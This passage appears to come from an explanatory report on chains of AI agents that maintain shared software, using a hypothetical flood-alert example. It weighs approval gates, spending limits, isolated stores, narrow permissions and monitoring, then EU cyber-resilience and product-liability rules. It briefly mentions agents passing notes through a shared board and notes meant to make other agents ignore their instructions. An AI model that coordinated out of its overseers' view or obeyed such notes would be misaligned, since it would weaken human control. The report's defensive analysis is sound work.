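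Huang and colleagues also ran two scanners before and after 876 changes that were meant to improve security. One scanner reported fewer serious warnings after the change in 15.2% of cases and more in 12.5%. The other reported fewer in 10.8% and more in 7.3%. The people who made these changes therefore usually had no independent sign that they had worked, although an unchanged score doesn't prove that a change failed, because scanners often disagree.

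### Limiting a chain before something goes wrong

Human approval is the most obvious limit. It makes most sense before steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending the first public flood alert. Requiring it for every edit to the guide would use up reviewers' time on changes that anyone can undo. If each review takes ten minutes, 100 changes a day need almost 17 hours of work. Approval also slows repairs. If the parser, skill and service each wait a day for a reviewer, wrong alerts can continue for three days after someone has written the fix. A tired reviewer may also approve a change without reading it, and then the delay does little to catch mistakes.

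Spending limits and publishing limits can operate without a reviewer. A spending limit stops an agent that keeps buying data or computing time, and a publishing limit slows the spread of bad artifacts. Both limits are crude. An agent that runs out of money halfway through a repair may leave the service worse than before, and a publishing limit restricts careful and careless maintainers equally. People can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Exempting corrections to existing artifacts would help with urgent repairs, but someone could then disguise new work as a correction.

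Another option is to give each task its own store, so that agents on different tasks can't read or write each other's files. This would have stopped agents from sharing notes the way they did in the OpenAI incident. But it would also have prevented the river chain, whose four agents worked for different people and found each other's work in shared places. A compromise is to let agents write only to their own store but read from a shared library, which new work enters after passing an admission test. This requires control over every place an agent can write, since a comment in a bug tracker can carry a message just as a file can.

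Hu and colleagues recommend giving skills only the permissions they need and monitoring them as they run. The river skill, for example, needs to read bulletins but not to publish packages or send money. Narrow permissions reduce the damage from a mistake, but someone has to set them for each task, and an agent may stop whenever it meets an unexpected case.

When agents share a store, its owner can monitor it for warning signs, such as many agents suddenly writing to one file or a note meant to make other agents ignore their instructions. Monitoring preserves the benefits of sharing, but it finds problems only after they start. The main board in the OpenAI incident filled up within hours, so a weekly check would have been too slow. Continuous checks would probably require another model, which may miss the same problems as the agents it monitors. Monitoring can also expose private work to whoever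 reads the alerts. An alert helps only if someone has the authority to stop the agents and knows what else depends on them.

### What the law already requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the seller is based. It takes effect in stages, alongside a separate law on compensation.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report attacks that exploit a flaw in their product, and severe security incidents |
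| 9 December 2026 | New rules on compensation for defective products, including software |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main security duties |

The act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must tell affected users too. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that these duties cover products already on sale. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, but ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* says the article on fines doesn't seem to apply until December 2027.

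Much of the river chain would fall outside the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. On that reading, software that someone gives away free is usually not "placed on the market", so the hydrologist's parser would be exempt. A service that runs on someone else's computers is usually outside the act too, unless it is part of a product and that product's manufacturer is responsible for it.

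A company that sells a flood-alert app in the EU would be covered. From December 2027, it must take reasonable care when it uses other people's components in the app, including free ones. If it finds a security flaw in the parser, it must report the flaw to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This would create some of the feedback that open registries lack.

The company must also keep a bill of materials, but *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* notes that the list only has to cover top-level dependencies and doesn't have to be public. If the app used the river skill directly, the company could list the skill and leave out the parser and the guide. The law therefore requires a record of only the first link, even if a repair depends on the third or fourth.

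The act also covers security, not accuracy. A fault that makes a parser read the wrong number probably isn't a vulnerability in the legal sense if attackers couldn't exploit it. The duty to report within 24 hours then wouldn't apply, even if people received the wrong flood alerts.

### Who is liable when nobody checked?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers harm from inaccurate software as well as insecure software. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the directive includes AI and applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. This could affect software that agents change every day.

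Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product regardless of fault, according to Inside Privacy. A company therefore can't escape liability by showing that an agent chose the skill and no employee read it. The lack of review may weaken the company's position, since it has less evidence that the product was safe. The company also can't exclude liability in a contract, as Reed Smith notes.

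If the parser's fault stops an alert and a flood ruins somebody's car, the owner would still have to prove that the defect caused the loss, for instance by showing that a warning would have given them time to move the car. The directive makes this easier by letting courts presume some facts unless the company disproves them. But it covers only harm to individuals, so a business that loses sales because of the same fault would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

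The claim would most likely fall on the company that sold the app. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, which would probably protect the hydrologist, and an agent can't be sued because it has no legal identity. The company might try to recover the money from a commercial supplier further up the chain, but it would need to show which link failed and which version it had used. Without records, it could end up paying for someone else's mistake.
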